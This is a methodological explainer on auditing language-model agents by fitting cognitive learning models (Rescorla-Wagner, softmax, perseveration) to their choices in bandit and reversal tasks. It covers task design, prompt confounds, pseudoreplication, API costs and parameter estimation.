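# Fitting cognitive learning models to language-model agents to audit how they respond to feedback

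## How agents learn from feedback and what an audit tries to measure

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, an AI system trained to continue text, repeatedly picks an action, such as running a command, and receives the result as text. To fit a cognitive learning model to an agent, researchers give the agent a repeated-choice experiment like those psychologists give to people, then find the few numbers that make a simple learning equation match its choices. These numbers measure how much good and bad outcomes shift the agent's later choices, and how often it tries something other than the option that has done best so far. An auditor would use them to predict how the agent will respond to feedback after deployment.

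An agent repairing a bug may find that its command to write to a file keeps failing. It can retry the command or change its approach. Retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary but is a waste if the folder is read-only, and the operator would like to know beforehand which the agent will do, and for how long. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) injected twelve kinds of fault into otherwise solvable repair tasks and gave eight language models 80 steps per attempt. Some faults cleared after one or two failed calls. Others needed outside help, and the agents had nearly always collected enough evidence to establish this after seven or eight steps, but they then made 39 more tool calls on average. The models differed widely. Two GPT-5.6 models always stopped on their own, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used all 80 steps in most runs.

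An operator can't simply pick the agent that persists least, because an agent can also stop too early. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human, the agent gave up in ten runs on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two models that never ran out of steps.

### Learning inside a session

While the agent works on its command, the surrounding program appends each command and its output to the text that the language model processes before the next action. The longer text changes the odds of each possible action, but the weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same. A change in behaviour that comes from the input alone is called in-context learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it in-context reinforcement learning when the input holds a history of actions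 and observations. In symbols, the next action a comes from a policy π_θ(a | C), where θ stands for the weights and C for the record so far. C grows with every step while θ stays fixed, which *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) treats as the defining constraint.

Retraining instead changes θ, which changes how the agent responds to every later record in every later session. An agent loses what it learned in context when the session ends, unless the operator saves the record and feeds it back in.

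In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) show how much an agent's behavior depends on the record of its past actions and their results. They took 300 histories of an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and cut each off just before the next action. They then sampled that action with and without the agent's latest tool call and its result in the history. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with this record and 48.8% without it.

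But an agent doesn't always act on what is recorded in its input. With its full history available, the same agent still looped in 29% of tasks, repeating an earlier call and getting an identical result. When the surrounding program summarised older history to save space, the figure rose to 57%. After the researchers retrained the model to prefer the actions that had broken its loops, the agent looped in 6% of tasks under the same summarising.

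So the record supplies the feedback, and the weights determine what the agent does with it. An audit tries to measure the agent's *learning disposition*, a stable tendency in how it changes its choices after feedback. But the jump from 29% to 57% happened without any change in the weights, so any disposition an auditor measures belongs to the language model together with the program around it.

### The bandit task and the Rescorla-Wagner model

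A disposition is hard to measure in real software repair because each failure has a different history and different alternatives. Psychologists use a much simpler setting called a *bandit task*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and sees the payoff of the option it chose. The task is difficult because choosing the option that looks best means missing a chance to learn about another.

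A language model does the whole task in text. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), the model reads a prompt that describes casinos with two slot machines each and lists the payoffs from past plays, then chooses the next machine. The researchers' program draws a payoff, adds it to the list and prompts the model again. One complete pass through the task is a *run*, which researchers usually treat as one participant.

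Responding to the failing command is roughly a bandit task. The agent can run the command again or change its approach, and it gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the fault clears by itself, it becomes a *reversal task*, a bandit task in which the better option changes without notice. This description leaves out the error message. "Permission denied" and "connection timed out" both count as 0, though an engineer would treat them quite differently, and a capable agent may too.

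The standard description of learning in such a task is the Rescorla-Wagner model. It keeps one number V for each option, the payoff expected from it, and corrects that number after each outcome r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error added to the old estimate. Suppose V = 0.5, the command succeeds (r = 1) and α = 0.2. The prediction error is 0.5, so V rises by 0.1 to 0.6. If the next attempt fails, the error is −0.6 and V drops to 0.48. The estimate would always equal the latest outcome if α were 1, and would never change if α were 0.

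With a single α, good and bad surprises count equally. A common extension, which Schubert and colleagues fitted, uses one learning rate (α+) for positive prediction errors and another (α−) for negative ones.

Estimates alone don't produce choices, so the learning model needs a second part that turns them into probabilities. This is the softmax rule. For options A and B,

P(A) = exp(βV_A) / [exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B)]

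where β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how consistently the fitted model picks the option with the higher estimate. Let V_A be 0.6 and V_B be 0.5. With β = 1 the model picks A about 52% of the time, barely better than a coin. With β = 10 it picks A 73% of the time, and with β = 50 more than 99%. Fitting means searching for the values of α+, α− and β under which the choices the agent actually made come out as probable as possible.

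### What the parameters would mean for the failing command

*Optimism bias* is α+ minus α− when that difference is positive, so that good surprises change the estimate more than bad ones. An agent with a strong optimism bias would go back to an unreliable command on the strength of one success. The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let the command succeed with probability p. Its estimate stops drifting when the average rise from successes equals the average fall from failures:

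p·α+·(1 − V) = (1 − p)·α−·V, which gives V = p·α+ / [p·α+ + (1 − p)·α−]

When the two learning rates are equal, the agent's estimate settles around p, the true success rate. If α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1, its estimate for a command that works half the time settles around 0.8, so the agent would act as though the command worked four times in five.

*Sensitivity to punishment* is how strongly losses change later choices. Some researchers measure it with a separate weight on losses; in this example it is α−. It determines how many failures the agent needs before it moves on, which an auditor can't work out from the optimism bias alone. For example, two agents have the same optimism bias of 0.3, but one has rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and the other has rates of 0.35 and 0.05. Both start with an estimate of 0.9 for the command, which has nearly always worked, and 0.5 for the alternative. Each failure multiplies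 the command's estimate by 1 − α−. The first agent's estimate drops to 0.36 after one failure, which is below the alternative. The second agent's estimate takes twelve failures to drop below the alternative.

β mostly determines how much an agent explores. An agent with a low β would sometimes drop the command, and later return to it, without any outcome prompting the change. This is *random exploration*, in which noise leads the agent to choose lower-valued options. In *directed exploration*, the agent chooses an option because its value is uncertain, as when it tries an untested fix to find out whether it works. The softmax rule above has no term for uncertainty, so it can't represent directed exploration unless the researcher adds one.

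Whether these tendencies are good or bad depends on the situation. An operator wants a low α− when the network drops out for a minute, but a high one when the folder is read-only.

"Learning" may also be the wrong word for what the agent does. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that when a language model's input lists past attempts with their rewards, its behaviour is closer to imitating those attempts than to learning from the rewards. Such an agent might rerun a failing command because that command appears many times in its record. Psychologists call repeating the previous choice regardless of its outcome *perseveration*. The equations above have no term for it, so fitting them to an agent that perseverates could easily give a misleadingly low α−. The fitted parameters can still usefully describe behaviour, but they are not evidence that the network computes prediction errors.

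### From conditioned animals to language models

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea of learning from prediction errors to Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioning and to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which held that animals repeat actions with pleasant results and drop actions with unpleasant ones. Leon Kamin later ran the decisive experiment, in which rats that had fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome learned nothing about a second cue presented alongside it. Pairing a cue with an outcome was evidently not enough for learning, and the outcome also had to be surprising. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into an equation in 1972. Their V was the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and researchers only later used it for the value of an option. The model had known gaps from the start (for example,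 it does not represent time within a trial), and Dudhabhate and Costa attribute its success partly to its simplicity and to how easily researchers could apply it to different tasks and species. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* applies the same one-line update to single bees.

Research on people shifted from looking for a general law of learning to studying how learners differ. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, define a person's *computational phenotype* as the set of interpretable parameters obtained by fitting such models to their behaviour. These parameters can help distinguish between explanations that are hard to separate from raw behaviour alone. For instance, children explore more than adults, and one study that Schurr and colleagues cite attributes this to directed exploration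 rather than noise. Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, list predicting treatment response and relapse among the possible clinical uses of the approach.

Researchers began using language models as experimental subjects around 2023, when Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz showed that the models could handle simple bandit problems from the text of the prompt alone. A year later, Schubert and colleagues fitted the two-rate model to the choices of Claude v1.3, and *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments and described the results as phenotypes. Those models are now several generations old, but the method has changed less, and *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) still fits a Rescorla-Wagner model with a softmax rule.

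### A description of past choices, or a forecast

A fit summarises choices the agent has already made in one task, but an operator needs to know what it will choose in a different one. A good fit does not guarantee a good forecast, as an example in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) shows. In a reversal task, one option gave a reward 80% of the time for 50 trials and then only 20% of the time. A model that assumes nothing except repetition predicted the recorded choices reasonably well, presumably because participants mostly stay with what they chose last. When the same model plays the task itself, it keeps favouring one option even after the reversal, so it doesn't reproduce the adaptation that the task was designed to measure.

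Applying fitted parameters to another task is harder still. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* reports on 291 people who did three learning tasks in one session. Their exploration or decision noise in one task partly predicted the same parameter in the others. Their learning rates did not appear to carry over. This may not hold for language-model agents, but if it does, α− from a slot-machine task would be of little use to the operator with the failing command.

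The limited evidence on whether agents have stable dispositions is mixed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents keep to a fixed strategy whatever the task demands. For example, agents that edit code aggressively at the outset do so on both simple and complex tasks. This suggests a stable disposition, but how an agent starts a task doesn't show how it responds to feedback. *TIDE* (2026) comes closer to measuring that response by calculating the share of an agent's actions that immediately repeat a cycle that has just led nowhere. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the share was 37.7% in FrozenLake, a grid-crossing puzzle, and 1.0% in a block-stacking puzzle. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, it was at or below 0.1% in all five environments tested. Repetition is easy to predict for an agent that almost never repeats itself, but for other agents, the rate in one environment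 could be a very poor estimate of the rate in another.

The standard an audit has to meet is *predictive validity*, the degree to which a measurement forecasts behaviour in a different situation that matters. An audit that estimates α+, α− and β from choices between imaginary slot machines meets it if an operator can use them to predict which of two agents will keep retrying a command that cannot succeed for longer, and which will give up on one that would have worked on the next try.

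## Choosing the task and collecting the choices

An audit starts with choosing a task, because a disposition can only be measured in a task where it changes the agent's choices. Bandit tasks differ in what the agent sees after each choice and in whether the payoffs change over time. These features determine which parameters an auditor can tell apart.

### What each task can separate

In the basic two-armed bandit, the agent sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Schubert and colleagues gave their model four pairs of slot machines and 24 visits to each pair, in random order. In two pairs, one machine paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the other two, both machines were equally good or equally bad. Every machine produces both wins and losses, so the choices carry information about both α+ and α−. But if the fitted α− is low, the agent may be discounting all bad news or only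 news that counts against its own choice. This task can't distinguish the two, because the agent never sees what the rejected option would have paid.

If the prompt also reports what the unchosen machine would have paid, the fitted model can distinguish an agent that favours good news in general from one that favours news supporting its choice. The model then has four learning rates, with an α+ for good news and an α− for bad news for each of the chosen and unchosen machines. An agent that favours good news in general has a higher α+ than α− for both machines. An agent that favours news supporting its choice has a higher α+ for the chosen machine but a higher α− for the unchosen one, because a loss there confirms that it chose well. Schubert and colleagues found this second pattern in Claude v1.3. However, a deployed agent rarely learns what a command it didn't run would have done, so the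 version that reports only the chosen machine's payoff is closer to its actual work.

Neither version isolates directed exploration. An agent mostly picks the option it values more, so the option it knows least about is usually also the one it values less, and choosing it could be noise or a search for information. The *horizon task* separates value from uncertainty by fixing what the agent sees first. In the version that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, the prompt lists four payoffs, and the agent then makes either one choice or six. Information is useless before a last choice, so the one-choice games provide a baseline. When the list shows one payoff from machine J and three from machine F, directed exploration means picking J more often with six choices left than with one. Games with two payoffs from each machine measure random exploration, which means following the difference in payoffs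 less closely with six choices left. These measures use only the first free choice, so they provide almost no information about how the agent learns from its own wins and losses.

In the *drifting four-armed bandit*, all four payoffs change gradually. Exploration stays useful for the whole run because an option the agent gave up on may since have become the best. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used this task and a two-armed bandit to estimate random and directed exploration. A weakness of the drifting task is that the most uncertain option is generally the one the agent has gone longest without choosing, so returning to it for information looks much like a habit of rotating between options. There is also no single trial at which the payoffs change, so an auditor can't count how many trials the agent took to recover.

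The *Iowa Gambling Task* has four decks of cards. Two pay large gains but lose money in the long run because of even larger losses, and the other two pay small gains but make money overall. Losses vary in size, so the task is suitable for estimating sensitivity to punishment as a weight on losses. But an agent can do badly for many reasons, such as underweighting losses, forgetting them quickly or repeatedly drawing from the same deck. *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared five learning models on the same choices before interpreting any parameters.

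### Why recovery needs a reversal task

The failing command calls for a reversal task, since something that used to work has stopped working. A stable bandit is a poor substitute. Take two agents, each with a single learning rate, 0.3 for one and 0.05 for the other, and an option that pays 1 in 80% of trials and 0 otherwise. Both estimates settle around 0.8. If both agents value the alternative at 0.4, they will nearly always choose the better option and earn about the same. Now let that option's success rate drop to 20%. After n more trials its estimate is, on average,

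0.2 + 0.6(1 − α)ⁿ

This falls below 0.4 after 4 trials for the first agent and after 22 for the second. The stable task barely reveals the difference, because once an agent has settled on an option, almost any learning rate predicts its next choice.

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) built a reversal task in which the agent chooses between two planets, E and V, and wins or loses 100 coins on each visit. The better planet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, except in some stretches, when both win half the time. The program moves to the next stretch once seven of the agent's last ten choices match the target planet, or after 16 trials if they don't. An auditor can then count how many trials the agent stays with the old planet after each reversal.

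Under this rule, an agent that learns quickly triggers more reversals than a slow one, so the parameters fitted to two agents come from different schedules. Switching at fixed times would avoid this, but some agents would then face a reversal before they had learned anything.

The prompt also includes a warning that the better planet may change several times. In a similar task, Coda-Forno and colleagues told the model that a switch comes every 18 to 22 trials. A deployed agent gets no warning before a folder becomes read-only, so an auditor interested in that situation should probably leave such warnings out.

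Even in a well-designed reversal task, an agent may lower its estimate a little after each loss, or it may conclude after two losses that the planets have swapped. Wang and colleagues point out that a Rescorla-Wagner fit does not fully separate these two processes. An agent with a high learning rate may therefore be detecting changes well rather than simply following the latest outcome.

### Writing the prompt

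Most researchers give the agent its history as a list, and Wang and colleagues put the trial number, choice and outcome on each line. A tally of wins and losses per option would be shorter, but it would lose the order of the outcomes, so the auditor couldn't tell whether recent losses influence the agent more than earlier ones. Prompt length used to be a constraint. Coda-Forno and colleagues cut one task from the 400 trials people complete to about 80 because some models couldn't process a longer prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page now lists a limit of about a million tokens (word fragments).

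Zhang and colleagues instead built up the history as a dialogue, which is closer to how a deployed agent receives the results of its commands. The program that runs an agent can change how often the agent loops, so an auditor should ideally run the task inside the operator's program, including any step that summarises old history.

The prompt should not prescribe the behaviour that the auditor wants to measure. In one of Coda-Forno and colleagues' tasks, the prompt includes a reminder that the model must explore both machines to get the best rewards. They used that task to study the model's confidence, so the reminder did little harm. If the task were used to measure exploration, the result would partly reflect how well the model follows instructions. Lin (2026) calls this problem instruction contamination in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

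Models can prefer an option for its name or its position. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, the models almost always chose planet X, the first one listed, on the first trial. X was also the better planet in every run with unequal payoffs, so the preference made the models look like faster learners than they were. Schubert and colleagues avoided this by drawing random letters for the machines and shuffling their order. Wang and colleagues tested other labels and the reverse order and found similar learning curves, but in their main experiment the first-listed planet, E, was the better one at the start of every run. Randomising which label gets the better payoff takes little effort.

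**Invalid answers.** The *Rigidity* experiments limited answers to one token and counted anything other than X or Y as a choice that earned nothing. This adds losses to the data that are unrelated to the agent's learning. Wang and colleagues asked again, up to five times, with a corrective instruction, and got a valid answer on every trial. Asking again is the better rule, provided the auditor logs how often it was needed. Some providers now let developers force answers into a fixed format, which should make invalid answers rare.

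An auditor should be much more reluctant to discard valid answers. Zhang and colleagues excluded two conditions in which models had repeated the same poor choices, reasoning that these models had failed to follow the instructions. That may be reasonable in a comparison with people, but in an audit the operator needs to know if an agent keeps repeating a losing choice.

**Sampling temperature** controls how randomly the provider's software draws each token from the model's probabilities. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Schubert and colleagues used 0, while Wang and colleagues kept the default of 1. If a model assigns 60% to option A, it will choose A on 60% of such trials at a temperature of 1 and on practically all of them at 0, so the fitted β will be far higher at 0 even though the model's weights are the same. The sensible setting is the one the operator uses.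 Lin notes that even at 0, rounding differences and unannounced model updates can change the output between runs.

**Reasoning.** Many models can write out reasoning before they answer, and *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* found that turning this on changes how they explore. The audited agent should therefore reason before it acts if the deployed one does. Reasoning can't always be switched off for comparison. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page lists modes with and without it, but OpenAI's settings for GPT-6 Astra run from low to max, with no "off". A model told to reply with one letter may still reason first, because the instruction restricts only the reply.

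### Why runs are not individuals

Published designs range from ten runs per model in some of Coda-Forno and colleagues' tasks to 200 runs of 250 trials in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Adding trials makes each run's parameter estimates more precise, and adding runs makes their average more precise. Lin suggests adding runs until the confidence interval narrows to a width the auditor chose in advance, which is easier to defend than choosing a round number of runs.

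The 200 runs all use the same weights and prompt, so they differ only because of random payoffs, shuffled labels and sampling noise. Their spread doesn't measure how much models differ from each other, or how the same model would behave under another prompt. People, by contrast, differ from each other in lasting ways. Analyzing these dependent runs as if they were 200 independent participants is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

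A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose estimates of α− vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and rewording the prompt shifts their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. With k wordings and n runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(0.1²/k + 0.2²/(kn))

The standard error for 200 runs of a single wording is 0.101. An auditor who looked only at the spread between those runs would report 0.014, about a seventh of the true uncertainty. Using 20 wordings with ten runs each reduces the standard error to 0.026 for the same number of calls.

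Comparing only a few models is less of a problem for an audit than for a scientific study. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only, which is all an operator choosing between two agents needs.

### When the model knows the task

The classic tasks and their data appear widely in the scientific literature. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists five horizon-task datasets, a drifting four-armed bandit and the Iowa Gambling Task among its experiments. A model trained on descriptions of the Iowa Gambling Task may avoid the bad decks because those descriptions identify them.

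Evidence from ordinary exams suggests that this worry is realistic. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the sampled questions on average. Most of the models also became less accurate as the wording moved further from the original. Bandit tasks are less vulnerable to memorisation than exams because the program draws new payoffs for every run, so there is no answer key to memorise. A model can still memorise the structure of the task, for example that the better option tends to switch, or memorise how people typically behave in it.

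Zhang and colleagues replaced the deck names A to D with random three-letter strings and rotated which name went with which deck, so a model cannot rely on recalling that deck A is bad. But a current model could well still recognise the game from its four options, large gains and occasional larger losses. A new cover story with different amounts and a different schedule hides the game better. Casinos and space travel recur in these experiments and are now familiar too, so an auditor might instead write about mirror servers that sometimes fail to deliver a file.

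To check whether a model recognises the task, Lin recommends comparing versions that differ in wording but not in substance, and treats systematic differences in the model's behaviour between them as a sign of retrieval from training data. This inference is weaker for learning tasks because the cover story can also affect how a model learns, as Schubert and colleagues found when they told Claude that someone else was choosing the machines. Reading the model's reasoning for mentions of a known experiment is an easy extra check, although a model can recognise a task without mentioning it.

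### What the choices cost

A design with 200 runs of 250 trials needs 50,000 calls. Each line of history takes about 12 tokens, and the average prompt contains about 125 lines plus the instructions. The average prompt is therefore roughly 1,600 tokens long, for a total of 80 million input tokens. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per choice, it produces 50 million output tokens. The table uses standard prices from late November 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page and Google Cloud.

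| Model | Input, no caching | Input, all read from cache | Reasoning | Total, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $800 | $80 | $2,500 | $3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $640 | $16 | $2,000 | $2,640 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $240 | $12 | $750 | $990 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $160 | $8 | $500 | $660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $8 | $0.80 | $25 | $33 |

With caching, the provider stores its processed copy of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. In a bandit task, each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a line, so nearly all the input could qualify for the lower price. For Fable 5.2, the input would cost about $26, including about $10 for new text. Caching would cut the total bill by less than a quarter when the model reasons, because most of the bill is for reasoning. Without reasoning, it would cut the bill from about $640 to under $30.

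The saving from caching depends on the prompt's layout and length. Wang and colleagues place a count of completed trials above the history, so each prompt differs from the previous one before the history begins, and the cache can supply only the opening instructions. Moving the count below the history solves this. A provider may also skip caching for short prompts without reporting an error, according to *Anthropic API pricing in 2026*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI. The longest prompt in this design has only about 3,150 tokens, so it is worth checking the cache figures returned with each answer.

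Running the task inside a deployed agent's program can cost far more. If that program adds 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions to every call, the total input grows by 500 million tokens, which for Fable 5.2 adds $4,000 without caching and about $100 with it.

Anthropic also halves its prices for batches, which are sets of calls that it processes when it has capacity. But each choice in a run depends on the previous outcome, so an auditor would have to send 250 batches one after another, each of which can take up to 24 hours, according to eesel AI. The horizon task suits batches much better because its opening payoffs are fixed in advance and only the first free choice matters, so a single batch can hold every game.

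None of this caching affects the data, because the model still generates a new answer each time. Lin warns about a different kind, in which software between the auditor and the model stores whole answers and returns them when a prompt is repeated. An auditor has to switch that off, or identical prompts will produce copied choices.

### What access the auditor needs

Fitting requires only choices and payoffs, which are all that Wang and colleagues used, so an outside auditor can study a commercial model without seeing its weights. The auditor does need to control the history the model sees and fix the model version and settings. Lin therefore advises against chat websites, which often hide the version and may carry over memories from earlier conversations. He also recommends keeping every prompt and raw answer with its date, since a provider may change or withdraw the model later.

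Some interfaces also report the probability that the model assigned to each possible token. If a model answers immediately and chooses E with a probability of 0.9, an auditor can read that probability from a single call, whereas estimating it to within 0.05 by sampling takes about 140 answers to the same prompt. Token probabilities help much less when the model reasons first. The reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes its answer, and the reported probability applies only to that one piece of reasoning. To find out how often such an agent would choose E, the auditor has to repeat the whole trial many times and count the choices.

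## Estimating the parameters from the choices

Fitting a learning model depends on the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the agent's recorded choices under a given set of parameter values.

### The likelihood of five choices

Suppose an agent chooses A and wins, chooses A three more times and loses each time, and then chooses B. If A means running a command and B means changing the approach, the agent changes its approach only after the command has failed three times. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the values of A and B both start at 0.5, and β is 5.

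The table compares an optimistic learner (α+ = 0.8, α− = 0.1), a balanced learner (0.4 for both) and a non-learner that picks at random once and then repeats its last choice 75% of the time. For each learner, it shows the value of A just before the choice and the probability of the choice the agent made. V_B stays at 0.5 throughout.

| Choice and outcome | Optimistic: V_A | Optimistic: probability | Balanced: V_A | Balanced: probability | Non-learner: probability |
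|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, loses | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| A, loses | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| A, loses | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Whole sequence | | 0.087 | | 0.028 | 0.053 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the likelihood. The optimistic learner makes the sequence about three times as probable as the balanced one does. The balanced learner correctly predicts the final switch, but it also predicts that the agent would leave A two choices earlier than it did. Its likelihood is slightly lower than the 0.031 for five coin tosses. The non-learner has the second-highest likelihood, so these choices only weakly favour optimism over habit.

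The rates of 0.8 and 0.1 were a guess, and α+ = 1 with α− = 0.25 fits the choices better. V_A then rises to 1 after the win and falls to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 after the losses. It is above V_B each time the agent returns to A and below V_B when the agent switches. Because the agent always picks the higher-valued option, a larger β always improves the fit. The likelihood is 0.12 at β = 5 and 0.47 at β = 50, and it approaches 0.5 as β grows without limit and the model's predictions of every choice after the first become perfect.

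A computer searching for the best β will therefore go up to the maximum the auditor set and report it. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, treat an estimate at its bound as a frequent sign of trouble, and estimates for real language models have also landed on their bounds. The choices don't determine the learning rates any better. Rates of 0.4 and 0.13 put the two options in the same order before every choice, and so do rates of 0.1 and 0.04. The optimism bias could be 0.75, 0.27 or 0.06, all with a perfect fit. From these solutions, the auditor can conclude only that α− is less than half of α+.

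### Maximum likelihood, priors and hierarchical fitting

*Maximum likelihood* estimation searches for the parameter values with the highest likelihood. Programs add the logarithms of the choice probabilities because the product of thousands of probabilities would be too small for a computer to store. An optimiser starts from some set of values and improves it step by step until no small change increases the likelihood.

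A search for the best-fitting parameters may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood when there is a higher one elsewhere. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, prove that the fitting problem is not convex, so an ordinary search has no guarantee of finding the best solution. The non-convexity comes from how the parameters combine. In their version of the model, a reward from k trials ago contributes αβ(1 − α)ᵏ to an option's current value. They relax the problem by requiring only that older rewards never count for more than newer ones. The relaxed problem is convex, and their method fits about as well as the best existing ones in much less time. The more common remedy is to restart the search from many random points and keep the best result. Wilson and Collins suggest plotting the best likelihood against the number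 of starts to see when further starts stop helping.

Maximum likelihood has the advantage of adding no assumptions to those of the learning model. But *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* points out that the estimates are often noisy when there is little data. A few bad estimates can distort an average. If 190 runs have a mean β of 5 and ten runs hit a bound of 100, the mean over all 200 is 9.75.

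**Estimation with priors** discourages extreme estimates. The auditor specifies a *prior*, which is how plausible each parameter value is before seeing any choices, and then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior. For the five choices, let the prior on β be an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, which makes larger values steadily less plausible. With the rates held at 1 and 0.25, the best β is now about 7 instead of infinity. A prior with a mean of 20 would give about 13, because the estimate depends mostly on the prior when there are only five choices. This is a weakness of the method, but after several hundred informative choices the estimate usually depends very little on the prior.

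**Hierarchical Bayesian fitting** estimates the prior from the data by treating each run's parameters as draws from a group distribution and estimating the group and the runs together. The method in *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* finds the best values for each participant given the current prior, updates the prior to fit all the participants, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Other programs draw thousands of samples and return a distribution for each parameter, which shows the auditor how uncertain the estimate is.

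Hierarchical fitting pulls unusual estimates towards the group mean, and pulls harder when the run contains little information. Suppose a group has a mean α− of 0.3, the true standard deviation between runs is 0.05, and the estimate from any single run has a standard error of about 0.15. A run estimated at 0.9 when fitted alone ends up at 0.36, because nine tenths of the variance between such estimates is error. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* states that hierarchical fitting gives better parameter recovery and more statistical power than fitting each participant alone.

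With people, this pull can hide real differences between individuals. Runs of one language model with one prompt have no such differences, so an auditor could even fit a single set of parameters to all of them. Different wordings of the prompt should have their own level in the hierarchy. If two agents share one group distribution, the fit pulls their estimates towards each other and understates the difference an operator wants to know about. An auditor can avoid this by giving the agents separate priors, as the anxiety study did for its high- and low-anxiety groups.

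For an audit with 200 runs of 250 trials, the method of estimation probably matters much less than the choice of learning model.

### Candidate learning models

An auditor normally fits several learning models, because a tendency that one model leaves out biases the estimates of the parameters it includes. Katahira (2025), in *Excessive Flexibility?*, describes this bias as a general consequence of fitting the wrong model.

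The simplest candidate has one learning rate and β, and the next has separate rates α+ and α−. A third adds perseveration. Wilson and Collins represent it with a second number for each option, the choice kernel K, which tracks how often the agent has recently chosen that option:

K ← K + α_c(a − K)

Here a is 1 if the agent just chose the option and 0 if it didn't, and α_c sets how quickly the influence of old choices fades. The softmax rule then uses βV + β_c·K for each option, so β_c measures the strength of the habit.

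Leaving perseveration out of the model is particularly risky for an audit of how agents handle losses. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with equal learning rates of 0.5 and a tendency to repeat choices. Fitting a model without perseveration wrongly gave a higher α+ than α−. Conversely, learners with unequal rates and no tendency to repeat choices appeared to perseverate when the fitted model allowed only one learning rate. A model with both perseveration and separate learning rates gave the correct result in both cases.

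They then fitted the models to the choices of 143 people who saw only the payoffs of their chosen options. The apparent optimism bias disappeared once the model included a habit that built up over several choices. The bias remained when only the latest choice could influence the next one, so a crude perseveration term may not be enough to account for habit. When they applied the combined model to two published datasets with reported asymmetries, they confirmed the asymmetry in only one.

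Other candidate models also change the value of the option the agent didn't choose. In a reversal task where one option is good and the other bad, a loss on A suggests that B is now the good one. A model can represent this inference by updating V_B as though B had given a reward of 1 − r. It can instead represent forgetting by letting V_B drift back to its starting value.

An *uncertainty bonus* captures directed exploration. The model adds b·U to each option's value before applying the softmax rule, where U measures how uncertain that value is, for example 1/√(n + 1) after n tries. In the five-choice sequence, A has had four tries and B none, so the final switch to B might result from B's larger bonus as much as from a drop in A's value. Estimating b reliably requires a task that separates uncertainty from value, such as the horizon task.

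Adding a constant to one option's value can account for a language model's preference for a label or position. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a preference for the left-hand option and fitted them with and without such a constant. The fits without it recovered both the learning rate and β much less accurately, because they treated the steady preference as noise.

### Choosing between the models

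More parameters nearly always raise the likelihood, whether or not they describe anything real. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) charges for them:

BIC = k·ln(T) − 2·ln(L)

where k is the number of free parameters, T the number of choices and L the highest likelihood the model reaches. The model with the lowest BIC wins. An extra parameter pays for itself only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than √T, or about 16 for a run of 250 choices.

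With very few choices, BIC's penalty for extra parameters is too small to prevent overfitting. For the five-choice sequence, the two-rate learner with unlimited β has a BIC of 6.2, compared with 6.9 for coin-tossing, which has no parameters, and 7.5 for the non-learner. The two-rate learner has the lowest, and therefore best, BIC, although five choices can't determine its three parameters. BIC is an approximation that assumes a long series of observations.

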